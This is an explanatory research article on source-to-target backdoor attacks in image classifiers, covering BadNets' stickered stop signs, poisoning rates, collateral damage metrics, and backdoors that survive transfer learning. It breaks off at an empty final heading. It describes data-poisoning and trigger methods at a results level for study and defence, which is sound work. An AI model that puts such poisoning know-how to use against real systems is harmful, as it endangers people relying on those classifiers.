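# Source-to-target backdoor attacks on image classifiers: turning one class into another, from stop signs to speed limits

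## What a source-to-target backdoor is and how its success is measured

A source-to-target backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants in an image classifier during training. The attacker picks a mark, called the trigger, and two classes of object, the source and the target. When the trigger appears on an object of the source class, the classifier reports the target class. Otherwise, it should behave like a model without the backdoor. In the usual example, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg reported in *BadNets* (2017), a classifier reads a stop sign (the source) as a speed limit (the target) once someone sticks a yellow square on it. The classifier still reads plain stop signs correctly. Ideally for the attacker, it also reads every other kind of sign correctly, even one with a yellow square on it. That last condition distinguishes a source-to-target backdoor from the more common kind, whose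 trigger works on objects of any class.

### How training plants a backdoor

An image classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in the pixels of an image and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. To set the parameters $\theta$, engineers collect images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ and run an algorithm that looks for the values

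$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $F_\theta(x_i)$ stands for the scores and the loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far they are from the label. The engineers then check the model's accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labelled images that they kept out of training.

That formula measures error against the labels supplied, so the algorithm fits wrong labels as well as right ones. Suppose an attacker adds training pictures of stop signs that have a yellow square on them and are labelled "speed limit". Ordinary stop signs still have their correct label, so the square distinguishes the two groups. The training algorithm can then lower the loss by finding parameters that make a square on a stop sign raise the speed-limit score.

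Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They brightened a single pixel in the corner of images of one digit, labeled those images as another digit, and repeated this for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. Error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the classifier gave the false label to at least 99.91% of digits with the bright pixel. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that an attacker has altered or added, and 10% was enough in these experiments.

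The validation check does not catch the backdoor because the validation images contain no triggers. Older forms of data poisoning aimed to lower a model's overall accuracy, and a user who measured accuracy would notice. Gao, Doan and colleagues stress in their review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) that a backdoored model passes the same test.

Stop signs with stickers also appear in research on adversarial examples, which differ from backdoors. An adversarial example is an input that someone alters after training to make an honestly trained model get it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites black and white stickers that researchers designed to make a classifier misread road signs. Here the attacker has to search for a pattern that fools the model,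 often a new one for each image, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses any convenient mark and makes the model respond to it.

A universal adversarial patch is somewhat like a backdoor trigger, because a single pattern fools a clean model on many images. Gao and colleagues liken such patches to a "ghost" backdoor. However, the patch depends on the model, and it usually succeeds less often than a trigger, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. A backdoor attacker can choose the trigger freely but needs access to both the training process and, later, the scene in front of the camera. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires control of both training and test data.

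### What the attacker controls

Researchers usually assume one of two threat models, meaning sets of assumptions about what the attacker can do.

Under one threat model, the attacker supplies part of the training data and an honest engineer trains the model. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) lists malicious data curators and crowdsourcing workers as possible attackers. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) considers an attacker who tampers with images that the victim collects from the web but never has access to the victim's model. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that becoming a malicious contributor is easier than stealing a model, which they assume adversarial examples require. The difference is smaller than they suggest, because Vassilev and colleagues describe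 adversarial attacks that only require querying a model, typically fewer than 1,000 times.

Under the other threat model, the attacker trains the model and hands it over. In Gu and colleagues' version, a user sends a contractor a training set and a description of the network, receives the parameters back, and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set reaches a threshold. The contractor may alter the data, change the training settings or even set parameters by hand. Downloading a ready-made model from a public repository carries a similar risk. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who obtains a model this way for a safety-critical system and can do little except run it on a small set of clean images. In their example, the model reads a stop sign with a QR code on it as a minimum-speed sign.

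Results for an attacker who controls training do not carry over to one who only contributes data. A contractor who trains the model can add terms to the loss function that help the finished model evade known defences, and Gao and colleagues report that success rates under outsourced training are usually close to 100%. A data contributor can influence the model only through images and labels, which stay with the victim as evidence. An engineer who trained on poisoned data can therefore search it for suspicious images, while a customer who bought a finished model can examine only the model.

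### Four kinds of backdoor

Popovic and colleagues describe a backdoor with a function $\phi$ that gives, for each true class $y$, the class that the model should report once the trigger is present. Writing $s$ for the source class and $t$ for the target class, the main kinds are these:

| Kind | Report for a triggered image of class $y$ | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Source-to-target | $t$ if $y = s$, otherwise still $y$ | source-specific, class-specific, one-to-one |
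| Source-agnostic | $t$, whatever $y$ is | class-agnostic, all-to-one |
| All-to-all | a different wrong class for each $y$, usually the next one in the list | one-shift |
| Untargeted | any class except $y$ | non-targeted |

Definitions differ on the condition "otherwise still $y$" in the top row. The activation-clustering paper counts a backdoor as successful if triggered images from the source class come out as the target class and images without the trigger are unaffected. This definition doesn't cover a yield sign with the sticker on it, so a trigger that works on every sign would qualify. *CASSOCK* (2022) is stricter and requires the model to still classify triggered images from other classes correctly. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) gives an example from face recognition in which sunglasses make the model take person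 A for person D, but it still recognizes person B in the same sunglasses. Both papers achieve this with cover images, which are training images from other classes that carry the trigger and keep their correct labels. "Source-to-target" here has the stricter meaning, although an attacker may choose several source classes.

Gao and colleagues found that most of the literature, on both attacks and defences, concerns source-agnostic backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor poisoning in general as making the model classify any image with the trigger as the target class.

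Xiang and colleagues point out that an all-to-all backdoor is a set of source-to-target attacks that share one trigger. Gu and colleagues trained a small MNIST network to classify each triggered digit as the next one, which requires detecting both the trigger and the digit underneath, and its average error was 0.56%. Even a simple classifier can therefore easily learn a response that depends on the source class, at least when the training set contains triggered examples of every class. An attacker who poisons only stop signs provides no triggered examples of the other signs.

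Gu and colleagues count any wrong label as a success for an untargeted backdoor. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use the term "untargeted" more loosely in *BadBone*. One of their labelling rules assigns a random wrong class, and the other assigns the next class in the list. The next-class rule gives each class a fixed target, so it is the same as the all-to-all mapping.

A second looseness matters more. People sometimes call a trigger untargeted when they mean that it works on any source class, which makes it source-agnostic, with a perfectly definite target. It is easy to see how the two ideas run together. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines an untargeted attack as one that leads to any incorrect class, then adds that it aims to degrade accuracy on all classes, which is a statement about the source. The claim that source-to-target backdoors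 are "harder than untargeted ones" can consequently mean either of two things:

- It is harder to make a trigger work on stop signs alone than to make it work on every sign. This compares source-to-target with source-agnostic backdoors.
- It is harder to make the model answer "speed limit" than to make it give any wrong answer. This compares source-to-target with untargeted backdoors proper.

Comparisons with untargeted and source-agnostic backdoors need separate evidence. A stop sign read as a speed limit is also a misread stop sign, so on the same model and images, the rate of targeted success can never exceed the error rate that measures an untargeted backdoor. Even so, there is some reason to think a fixed target is easier to train. In *CUBA*, Wu and Zhang (2025) wanted triggered images to scatter over a range of wrong classes. They observed that ordinary backdoor training makes a model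 overconfident on triggered images, and they had to rescale the model's scores and change the loss function to stop it from settling on particular wrong answers. Confining the attack to one source class is plainly an extra requirement that source-agnostic backdoors don't have, but only experiments can show how much harder it makes the attack.

### Three rates, and why one is not enough

Write $f(x)$ for the class that the model reports and $T(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger added. Let $D$ be a set of labelled test images, $D_s$ the images in it from the source class, and $D_o$ the images from every class other than the source and the target. Then

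$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : f(x) = y\}|}{|D|}$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in D_s : f(T(x)) = t\}|}{|D_s|}$$

$$\text{collateral damage rate} = \frac{|\{x \in D_o : f(T(x)) = t\}|}{|D_o|}$$

The attacker wants clean accuracy close to that of a model trained without the backdoor, a success rate near 100% and a collateral damage rate near zero. Xiang and colleagues use "collateral damage" for cases where the attacker specifies one source class and one target class, but the trained model also classifies triggered images from other classes as the target.

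Such damage doesn't hinder the attack itself, because the sticker is on a stop sign and the model still misclassifies that sign as the attacker intended. But it makes the backdoor more likely to be discovered. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) gives an example from face recognition, where an innocent person who happens to wear the trigger, or something like it, may be misidentified and arouse suspicion.

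Papers use different names for these quantities, which can cause mistakes. The collateral damage rate is called the "false positive rate" in *CASSOCK*, the "non-source class ASR" in the OmClic paper and the "suspicion rate" in the physical-backdoor paper. The physical-backdoor paper uses "false positive rate" for source-class images in which an object resembling the trigger sets off the backdoor. Definitions of "attack success rate" also differ. Gao and colleagues define it over triggered test images in general, which suits source-agnostic attacks. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* averages it over every possible target class. Many papers exclude images of the target class, but Popovic and colleagues include them and consider the difference small when rates are near 100%.

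*T-Backdoor* (2026) studies attacks on data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full frames. It reports success and collateral damage rates separately. With three source classes, two of its triggers had almost the same success rate, 79% and 81%, but their collateral damage rates were 41% and 27%.

Pooling the images into one rate loses even more. Take an invented classifier for 43 kinds of road sign, the number in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of sign images that is common in backdoor research. A tester adds the trigger to 100 images of every class except the target, 4,200 images in all. Of the 100 stop signs, 95 come out as the target speed limit. Of the 4,100 images from the other 41 classes, 10%, or 410, do the same. The attack success rate is 95% and the collateral damage rate is 10%. The pooled rate is

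$$\frac{95 + 410}{4200} = \frac{505}{4200} \approx 12\%.$$

The backdoor works on nearly every stop sign, but a reader who saw only the 12% might conclude that it had mostly failed. The 12% also doesn't show that about four in five of the flipped images are not stop signs. A weak source-agnostic backdoor that flips 12 images in every class would get the same score. A perfect source-to-target backdoor, which flips all 100 stop signs and nothing else, would score 2.4%.

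Gaps like this occur in real measurements. In *Demon in the Variant* (2019), one backdoored model classified 99.6% of source-class images as the target when the trigger was present, compared with 54.6% of images across all classes. Even a separate collateral damage rate is an average. In the invented example, the 410 stray flips could be ten from each class, or every yield sign and about 8% of the rest. A tester would need a class-by-class count to know which.

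## 2017: the stop sign that a sticker turned into a speed limit

The stop-sign example comes from a study that Gu and colleagues presented as a four-page workshop paper in 2017 and later expanded into a journal article. They wanted to know whether an ordinary network could contain a backdoor. An attacker free to design the network could build a backdoor from separate parts: one network that recognizes the object, another that looks for the trigger, and a final layer that chooses between their outputs. But a customer who outsources training usually specifies the network's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers, and would notice extra parts. The attacker can choose only the parameters, so a single network has to both recognize the object and detect the trigger.

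### Ninety pairs of digits

The first test used MNIST digits and a small network. The network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to pick out local shapes, and two fully connected layers, which combine those shapes into a score for each digit. Trained without a backdoor, it was 99.5% accurate. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner was dark in every ordinary image, so none could set off the backdoor by accident. In some runs they had to adjust the training settings as well as the data, which a contractor can do but someone who only contributes data cannot.

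The single-pixel backdoor, tested with a separate network for each of the 90 pairs of digits, failed on at most 0.09% of digits carrying the trigger. The worst case was turning a 1 into a 5.

That figure is suspiciously good. The clean network misread 0.10% of zeros, its easiest digit, and 1.19% of nines, its hardest. If a backdoored network had to recognize a nine before changing its label, it should have failed on roughly 1% of triggered nines. The all-to-all network, which was trained to output the next digit up, fits this expectation, with an error rate of 0.99% on nines both with and without the trigger. The single-pair networks had lower error rates than this explanation would allow, which suggests that they relied mostly on the pixel and hardly needed to identify the digit. This evidence is indirect, because the published error rates for triggered images cover only the source digit.

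Gu and colleagues also found first-layer filters in the all-to-all networks that seemed to detect only the trigger. When they raised the share of triggered training images from 10% to 33% and then 50%, the backdoor became more reliable and accuracy on plain digits fell slightly.

### Three stickers on US road signs

The road-sign test used 8,612 pictures from US roads, each with a box marking where the sign was. The model was a detector called Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions that might contain a sign, then classifies each region as a kind of sign or as no sign. This version distinguished only three broad classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs.

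The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. Gu and colleagues added them digitally, scaling each sticker in proportion to the sign but not tilting it to match the sign's angle. For each design, they trained one network to classify stop signs bearing that sticker as speed-limit signs.

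| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stop signs read correctly | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Plain speed-limit signs read correctly | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Plain warning signs read correctly | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average on plain signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
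| Warning signs with sticker read as speed limits | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

All three backdoors worked on more than 90% of stop signs. Gu and colleagues describe the accuracy on plain signs as comparable to the clean network's, which is fair for the averages but less so for individual classes. The network with the bomb trigger misread nearly a quarter of plain speed-limit signs, and its accuracy on that class was 12 points below the clean network's. A customer who checked each class separately might have noticed. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) mentions an earlier proposal to detect backdoors this way, by looking for a loss of accuracy concentrated in the target class.

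The loss may have been specific to one training run, though. On their code release page, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg give results from a rerun with a slightly different implementation and a different data split. All three backdoored networks were within about a point of the honestly trained one on plain speed-limit signs, and they still classified 90.9% to 92.1% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. As a control missing from the paper, they also tested the honestly trained network on stickered stop signs. It classified fewer than 1.5% of them as speed limits, so the backdoor caused almost all of the flips, not the sticker hiding part of the sign.

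Gu and colleagues then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence, which is its score for a single photograph and not a success rate. The test still showed that a backdoor trained on digitally pasted squares can respond to a real piece of paper. Tests from a moving car came years later.

### Was the untargeted attack easier?

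The study also included an untargeted attack, in which triggered signs of all three classes had a randomly chosen wrong label. Gu and colleagues reported the results for the yellow square. Accuracy was 86.4% on plain signs and 1.3% on signs with the sticker. The untargeted attack therefore succeeded on 98.7% of signs, while the source-to-target attack with the same sticker succeeded on 90.3% of stop signs. This difference of about eight points does not necessarily mean that requiring a particular wrong label made the attack less successful.

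I don't think the numbers support this.

An ordinary mistake by the detector, such as missing a stop sign or reading it as a warning sign, counts as a success for the untargeted attack but a failure for the source-to-target attack. The honest network got 10% of plain signs wrong, and 18% of signs with the yellow square. A source-to-target success rate of 90% to 94% is about the same as this detector's accuracy on signs in general, so ordinary errors could explain the whole gap. Gu and colleagues do not break down the results for the remaining 9.7% of stop signs.

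The small number of classes also matters, because a stop sign has only two wrong labels here. A network whose errors were split evenly between them would output "speed limit" in about half of those errors, even if the attacker hadn't targeted that class. With the 43 classes of GTSRB, evenly split errors would land on a given wrong class about once in 42 tries. A test with three classes can't show how much harder a fixed target becomes as the number of classes grows. The digit networks had ten classes and output the target class almost every time, but the study has no untargeted digit attack to compare them with.

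The two attacks probably differed in their training data as well. The source-to-target networks needed triggered examples of stop signs only, while the untargeted ones had triggered examples of everything. When Liu and colleagues reproduced the untargeted attack, they added a triggered copy of every one of their 6,889 training images, so half of the enlarged training set carried the sticker. They reported a success rate of 99.2%, using yet another definition:

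$$\text{success} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on triggered signs}}{\text{accuracy on plain signs}}.$$

By this formula, the network without a backdoor in the 2017 study would score $1 - 82.0/90.0 \approx 9\%$, only because the yellow square made signs harder to classify.

Liu and colleagues call the untargeted attacker's task "much easier" because any misclassification counts as a success. They were explaining why their defence reduced the success rate of a targeted attack on face recognition to zero but left the untargeted sign attack at 29%. They are right that any misclassification counts, but the two attacks used different data and networks, so comparing the results doesn't show how much easier the untargeted task is.

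### What nobody measured

The empty bottom row of the table matters more for source-to-target backdoors than any of the success rates. A network that has seen the sticker only on stop signs can fit its training data with either of two rules:

- A stop sign with a sticker is a speed limit.
- Anything with a sticker is a speed limit.

Both rules give the same answer for every image in the training set, and both give a high attack success rate. Telling them apart requires testing the sticker on a warning sign, since "speed limit" is already the right answer for a speed-limit sign. Gu and colleagues marked the results for triggered speed-limit and warning signs as not applicable, presumably because the attack assigned those signs no new label. They left the same entries empty in the journal version, and the rerun tested the sticker on stop signs only. The best-known example of a source-to-target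 backdoor therefore has no reported collateral damage rate, and it may have been source-agnostic.

In the last convolutional layer of one sign network, they found three groups of neurons, the network's individual computing units, that became active only when the sticker was present. But this network came from the untargeted attack, where the sticker was supposed to work on every sign, so the finding doesn't show whether a sticker meant only for stop signs would also work on others. Experiments in 2019 tested triggers on classes other than their source and found that they often do work there.

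### From US signs to Swedish ones

Many users download a network that somebody else has trained and adapt it to their own task, a practice called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues asked whether a backdoor in the downloaded network would survive this adaptation.

Gu and colleagues had good reason to think that a backdoored model could reach such a user. In the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular repository, they found that 20 of 27 model pages listed no cryptographic hash, the short code that lets a user check whether a file has been altered. One popular model had a hash that didn't match the file, and no one had pointed this out in its 25 comments. The Keras library had a function for checking hashes, but a bug kept it from working. When they replaced a hash with zeros, the model still loaded. They reported the bug and recommended that repositories adopt digital signatures, as software distributors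 already had.

The transfer test simulates a user who downloads the backdoored US network to recognize Swedish signs in five categories. The user keeps the convolutional layers unchanged and retrains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on plain signs | Accuracy on signs with sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
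| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US network, trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored US network, trigger neurons amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The sticker lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points and the clean network's by 2.5, so at least part of the backdoor had survived. The effect varied by type of sign. On Swedish warning signs, the sticker lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 22.6 points, but it also lowered the clean network's by 17.3.

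The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a 25% drop. That fits the amplified version, in which the attacker multiplies the input weights of the trigger neurons before releasing the model. With 20-fold amplification, accuracy on stickered signs was 25.1 points below the clean network's. Amplification also lowered accuracy on plain signs, which a user might notice.

The backdoor survived as a loss of accuracy, and Gu and colleagues did not test whether the sticker still produced a particular wrong answer. That is unlikely, because the user keeps the convolutional layers, which contain the neurons that detect the sticker, but discards the layers that connect those neurons to the answer "speed limit". The new layers train on clean images, which do not activate the trigger neurons. Liu and colleagues explain, in discussing their own defence, that training does not adjust the weights of neurons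 that no training image activates. When a sticker later appears, the trigger neurons probably feed something close to random noise into the Swedish classifier, which disrupts its answer but does not push it towards a particular class.

### Can a chosen answer survive retraining?

Ordinary backdoors survive retraining in some experiments but not in others. Liu and colleagues briefly retrained their backdoored networks on clean data for the same task, a milder test than changing the task. The untargeted sign attack's success rate fell from 99.1% to 92.1%, but the targeted face-recognition attack's fell from 100% to zero. In an experiment from *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023), retraining just the last layer cut a digit backdoor's success rate from 100% to 57% on the same digits, and to 0.25% on a related collection of handwritten characters. *TrojanZoo*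 (2020), a comparison of many attacks, found that the BadNets method carried over to some extent from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to the smaller CIFAR10, while most attacks failed in the opposite direction. A survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), concludes that retraining all the layers together virtually removes an ordinary backdoor.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) came closest to repeating the Swedish test, moving a network from German signs to Belgian ones. They found that a BadNets backdoor faded slowly as the user retrained the network. They too measured only lost accuracy. Their own backdoor, built into the network's architecture, persisted, but the attacker could not count on a particular wrong answer because that depends on parameters the user trains later.

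An attack designed for transfer learning can do better. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) tied the trigger to the target class's internal features instead of its label. The attacker alters the earlier layers so that any image with the trigger produces nearly the same internal signal as a real image of the target. If the user keeps those layers unchanged and trains new ones to recognize the target, the new layers will also classify triggered images as the target. The released model does not need to include the target among its classes.

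Yao and colleagues hid such a backdoor in a classifier for German signs, then retrained its last two layers on 17 classes of US signs. The retrained network classified every test image with the trigger as the chosen US class. Its accuracy on images without the trigger was 85.6%, against 84.7% for a network built from a clean classifier. The attack also had a 100% success rate when the attacker's only examples of the target class were smartphone photographs of US stop signs, and averaged 67.1% with a single photograph. The photographs only supplied examples of the target class, so the experiment did not test real stickers.

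The method limits the attacker in two ways. The trigger must be a specially computed pattern, since random patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time on signs, so the attacker can't choose any mark they like, such as the Post-it note. The user must also leave the altered layers unchanged. In a face-recognition test, success fell to 0% once retraining included a layer earlier than the one that held the backdoor.

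*BadEncoder* (2021) applies a similar idea to encoders, networks that turn images into general-purpose features that others use to build classifiers. The trigger was a plain white square. Sign classifiers built on two backdoored encoders classified 98.64% and 95.04% of triggered GTSRB images as "priority sign", compared with less than 3% for classifiers built on clean encoders. But the attack depends on the finished classifier correctly classifying a reference picture of the target. On another dataset, the attack's success rate was 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23% with three different reference pictures of a truck.

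More recent attacks still work when the user retrains more of the network. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) reports over 80% success for a chosen target after users adapted an image classifier to object detection, while the other attacks it compared fell to almost zero. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) let the user retrain every layer on clean data and reached success rates of up to 97%. They also used a strict count that includes only images that do not belong to the target class and that the network did not already assign to it without the trigger. In a test on aerial photographs, where the attacker and the user had different datasets, the trigger flipped 87% of such images to "parking lot", compared with 18% for the best earlier targeted method. The attacker still has to guess the user's task and target class well enough to collect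 similar data.

So a chosen target can survive retraining, which the Swedish test had left open. Yao and colleagues, *BadEncoder*, and Jin and colleagues don't test whether a chosen source can survive too, because their triggers are meant to work on images of any class. For the strict form of the stop-sign attack to survive, the retrained network would have to keep responding to the sticker, but only on stop signs.

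## 2019: the trigger spreads beyond its source class

In 2019, two research groups independently put a trigger on images from classes that the attacker had not poisoned. Both found that the backdoor also changed the predicted class of many of those images. A network trained with the trigger on only one class does not restrict its response to that class without further training.

### Signs the attacker left alone

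In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a trigger planted in images of one class also works on images of other classes, which the 2017 study had not done. They used GTSRB, a dataset with 43 classes of traffic sign, and a small network with six convolutional layers. They pasted a small box onto 200 images from one class, labelled them as the target class and added them to the training set, where they made up 0.5% of the images. After training, they put the box on test images of every class and counted how many the network assigned to the target. They ran each experiment five times and reported averages.

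The network assigned 99.6% of triggered source images to the target, but it did the same with 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. The second figure includes the source class and, apparently, images that belonged to the target class anyway. Removing both makes little difference. If every class had the same number of test images, the rate $x$ for the other 41 classes would satisfy

$$\frac{99.6 + 100 + 41x}{43} = 54.6, \quad \text{so } x \approx 52.4.$$

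The box changed the classifier's prediction for about half of the signs that the attacker had not targeted. This is a rough estimate because GTSRB has more pictures of some signs than of others.

Tang and colleagues then varied the number of poisoned images and the number of source classes.

| Source classes | Poisoned images | Source images read as target | All images read as target | Trigger-only images read as target |
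|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 99.6% | 54.6% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 400 | 99.4% | 56.7% | 99.1% |
| 1 | 600 | 99.7% | 59.9% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 99.6% | 67.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 400 | 99.4% | 69.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 600 | 98.6% | 74.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 800 | 99.2% | 78.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 99.1% | 83.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 99.4% | 95.8% | 100% |

Increasing the number of poisoned images of the same sign from 200 to 2,000 raised the overall rate only from 54.6% to 67.1%. Drawing the 2,000 images from ten classes instead of one raised it to 95.8%. Part of that rise occurs because more of the test images then belong to a source class. But the same rough correction still gives about 94.5% for the 32 classes that were neither source nor target, so the variety of the poisoned images matters more than their number.

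Accuracy on plain signs stayed between 96.0% and 96.7% throughout.

Tang and colleagues conclude that poisoning a single class is enough to create a source-agnostic backdoor. That overstates the result for 200 images, where nearly half of the other signs were not classified as the target. The box trigger would have been unreliable for an attack meant to work on every sign, and far too broad for an attack on just one.

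For the last column of the table, Tang and colleagues pasted the box onto random images that belonged to none of the 43 classes. The network assigned at least 98.7% of these to the target. They infer that the network detects the box separately from the sign and uses it as a second route to the target class. The test shows that the box works without a sign underneath, but not that the sign is irrelevant. The classifier must choose one of the 43 classes even for a meaningless picture, and with no real sign to raise another class's score, a fairly weak push towards the target is enough. On real signs, the same box succeeded about half as often.

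The researchers also plotted the output of the network's second-to-last layer, reduced to two dimensions. Triggered images from two different source classes partly overlapped, and both groups lay apart from genuine images of the target class, even though the network gave all of them the same label. One would expect this pattern if the box dominated the network's internal signals.

### Collateral damage, class by class

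Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, introduced the term "collateral damage" and measured it for each class. They added 1,000 pictures of cars, each with a trigger and the label "truck", to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One trigger changed four pixels, and the other was a chessboard pattern across the whole picture, too faint for people to notice.

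Xiang and colleagues trained 25 networks for each trigger, and the average success rates on cars were 97.8% and 97.4%. They then added the trigger to 1,000 test images from each of the eight classes that were neither source nor target, and recorded how many the network classified as trucks. This gave 200 class rates per trigger, which they plotted as histograms. In many of the networks, the trigger also caused a substantial number of images from these other classes to be classified as trucks.

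The paper tests a method that tries to identify the source and target classes of a hidden backdoor. On the 25 chessboard networks, it always found the right target but named the wrong source twice. Whenever it made this mistake, with either trigger, the real trigger caused more than 88.4% of images from the wrongly named class to be classified as trucks. These cases are not typical, because the method is most likely to name the wrong source when the trigger also works well on another class. But they show that a class the attacker never poisoned can be misclassified almost as reliably as the source.

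*L-RED* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) later tightened the definition, so that a class suffers collateral damage if the network assigns significantly more of that class's images to the target class with the trigger than without it. The comparison matters for classes that look alike, because a network that already mistakes some cars for trucks would otherwise seem to have a damaged car class before anyone added a trigger.

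The 2019 paper attributes the trigger's effect on other classes to their resemblance to the source class, which lets a rule learned on the source apply to them too. The 2020 paper suggests instead that the network may learn the trigger independently of the source class, in which case the trigger could affect any image.

### Why one push flips several signs

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. Suppose the target class is an 80 km/h speed limit. For a plain sign of class $k$, let the margin $m_k$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of the target. The larger the margin, the further the network is from mistaking that sign for an 80. Suppose also that the trigger adds a fixed amount $b$ to the target's score and changes nothing else. The sign then flips when

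$$b > m_k.$$

| Sign | Margin $m_k$ | Result when $b = 7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Another speed limit | 3 | flips |
| Yield | 5 | flips |
| Stop | 6 | flips |
| No entry | 8 | stays correct |

The attacker wanted to flip only the stop sign, which requires $b$ to exceed 6. But any such $b$ also exceeds 3 and 5, the thresholds for the yield sign and the other speed limit, so those signs flip too, although the attacker never poisoned either. Lowering $b$ to 5.5 would be worse for the attacker, because only the two unintended signs would flip.

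A fixed push can flip stop signs alone only if stop has the smallest margin of all the classes. With a stop margin of 2, for example, $b = 2.5$ would flip only stop signs. But an attacker who wants a dangerous mistake will probably choose two signs that look different and mean different things, so other signs are likely to be closer to the target than stop signs are. Flipping stop signs alone then requires a push that depends on the class. With a stop margin of 6, the push must be more than 6 on a stop sign, but less than 3 on another speed limit sign, 5 on a yield sign and 8 on a no-entry sign.

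Ordinary poisoning gives the network no reason to learn this. Consider just two classes and the usual loss function for classifiers, cross-entropy. The loss on a triggered stop sign with the label "80" is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,6-b}\right),$$

which is 0.31 at $b = 7$ and 0.02 at $b = 10$. Training therefore keeps rewarding a larger push after the stop sign has already flipped. At $b = 10$ the no-entry sign flips as well, and nothing in the training set counts against that, because the training set contains no no-entry signs with a trigger.

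The model plausibly explains the GTSRB table. Poisoning more images of one sign may raise $b$ somewhat, and the damage grows slowly. Adding source classes has a stronger effect because $b$ must then exceed the largest of their margins. If the attacker adds no-entry signs, $b$ must exceed 8, and all four signs flip. Real margins also vary from picture to picture, so a class can have a damage rate of 50% instead of flipping all at once.

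### How well the model fits real networks

Two studies from 2026 support the idea that a trigger adds roughly the same thing to every image. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, examined networks that cut an image into patches and process the patches together. They compared the internal signals for the same pictures with and without a trigger and averaged the differences. Writing $h(x)$ for the signals at one layer, the average is

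$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(T(x_i)) - h(x_i)\big).$$

They then added $r$ to the signals of clean pictures, which contained no trigger. Across 33 backdoored networks, this caused an average of 93.7% of clean pictures to be classified as the target class. When they altered the networks' parameters to remove the direction $r$, the real trigger's success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures barely changed.

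In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) did the reverse on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. They estimated the average shift from 100 pairs of pictures and subtracted it from the signals of triggered images. Subtracting it at the best layer brought accuracy on triggered images to within 1% of accuracy on clean ones for more than half of the combinations of attack, dataset and network they tried. In the worst case, accuracy reached 84.1%, compared with 97.5% on clean images. The evidence for the true class had apparently survived the trigger's effect, as the additive model describes.

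Neither study answers the question for source-to-target backdoors. Both examined ordinary backdoors that the attacker had not tried to confine to a source class, where the same shift for every class is the obvious thing for a network to learn. The shift also occurs partway through the network, and later layers can turn the same shift into different changes in the final scores.

In *L-RED*, Xiang and colleagues trained ten networks to classify planes as cars when a four-pixel trigger was present. On average, the trigger also caused more misclassifications among birds and ships than among the other unpoisoned classes. In the simplest version of the model, the trigger pushes every image equally towards the target class, so trucks should have been among the first to flip because they look most like cars. Birds and ships have more in common with planes, including backgrounds of sky or water. The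 result therefore favours the 2019 explanation that the trigger affects other classes more when they resemble the source class.

The trigger shifts the classifier's predictions toward the target class even for images outside the source class that the attacker intended. Part of this shift probably applies to every image, and part grows with an image's resemblance to the source class. The GTSRB results can't separate the two effects because the table doesn't give rates for individual classes.

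### Teaching the exception

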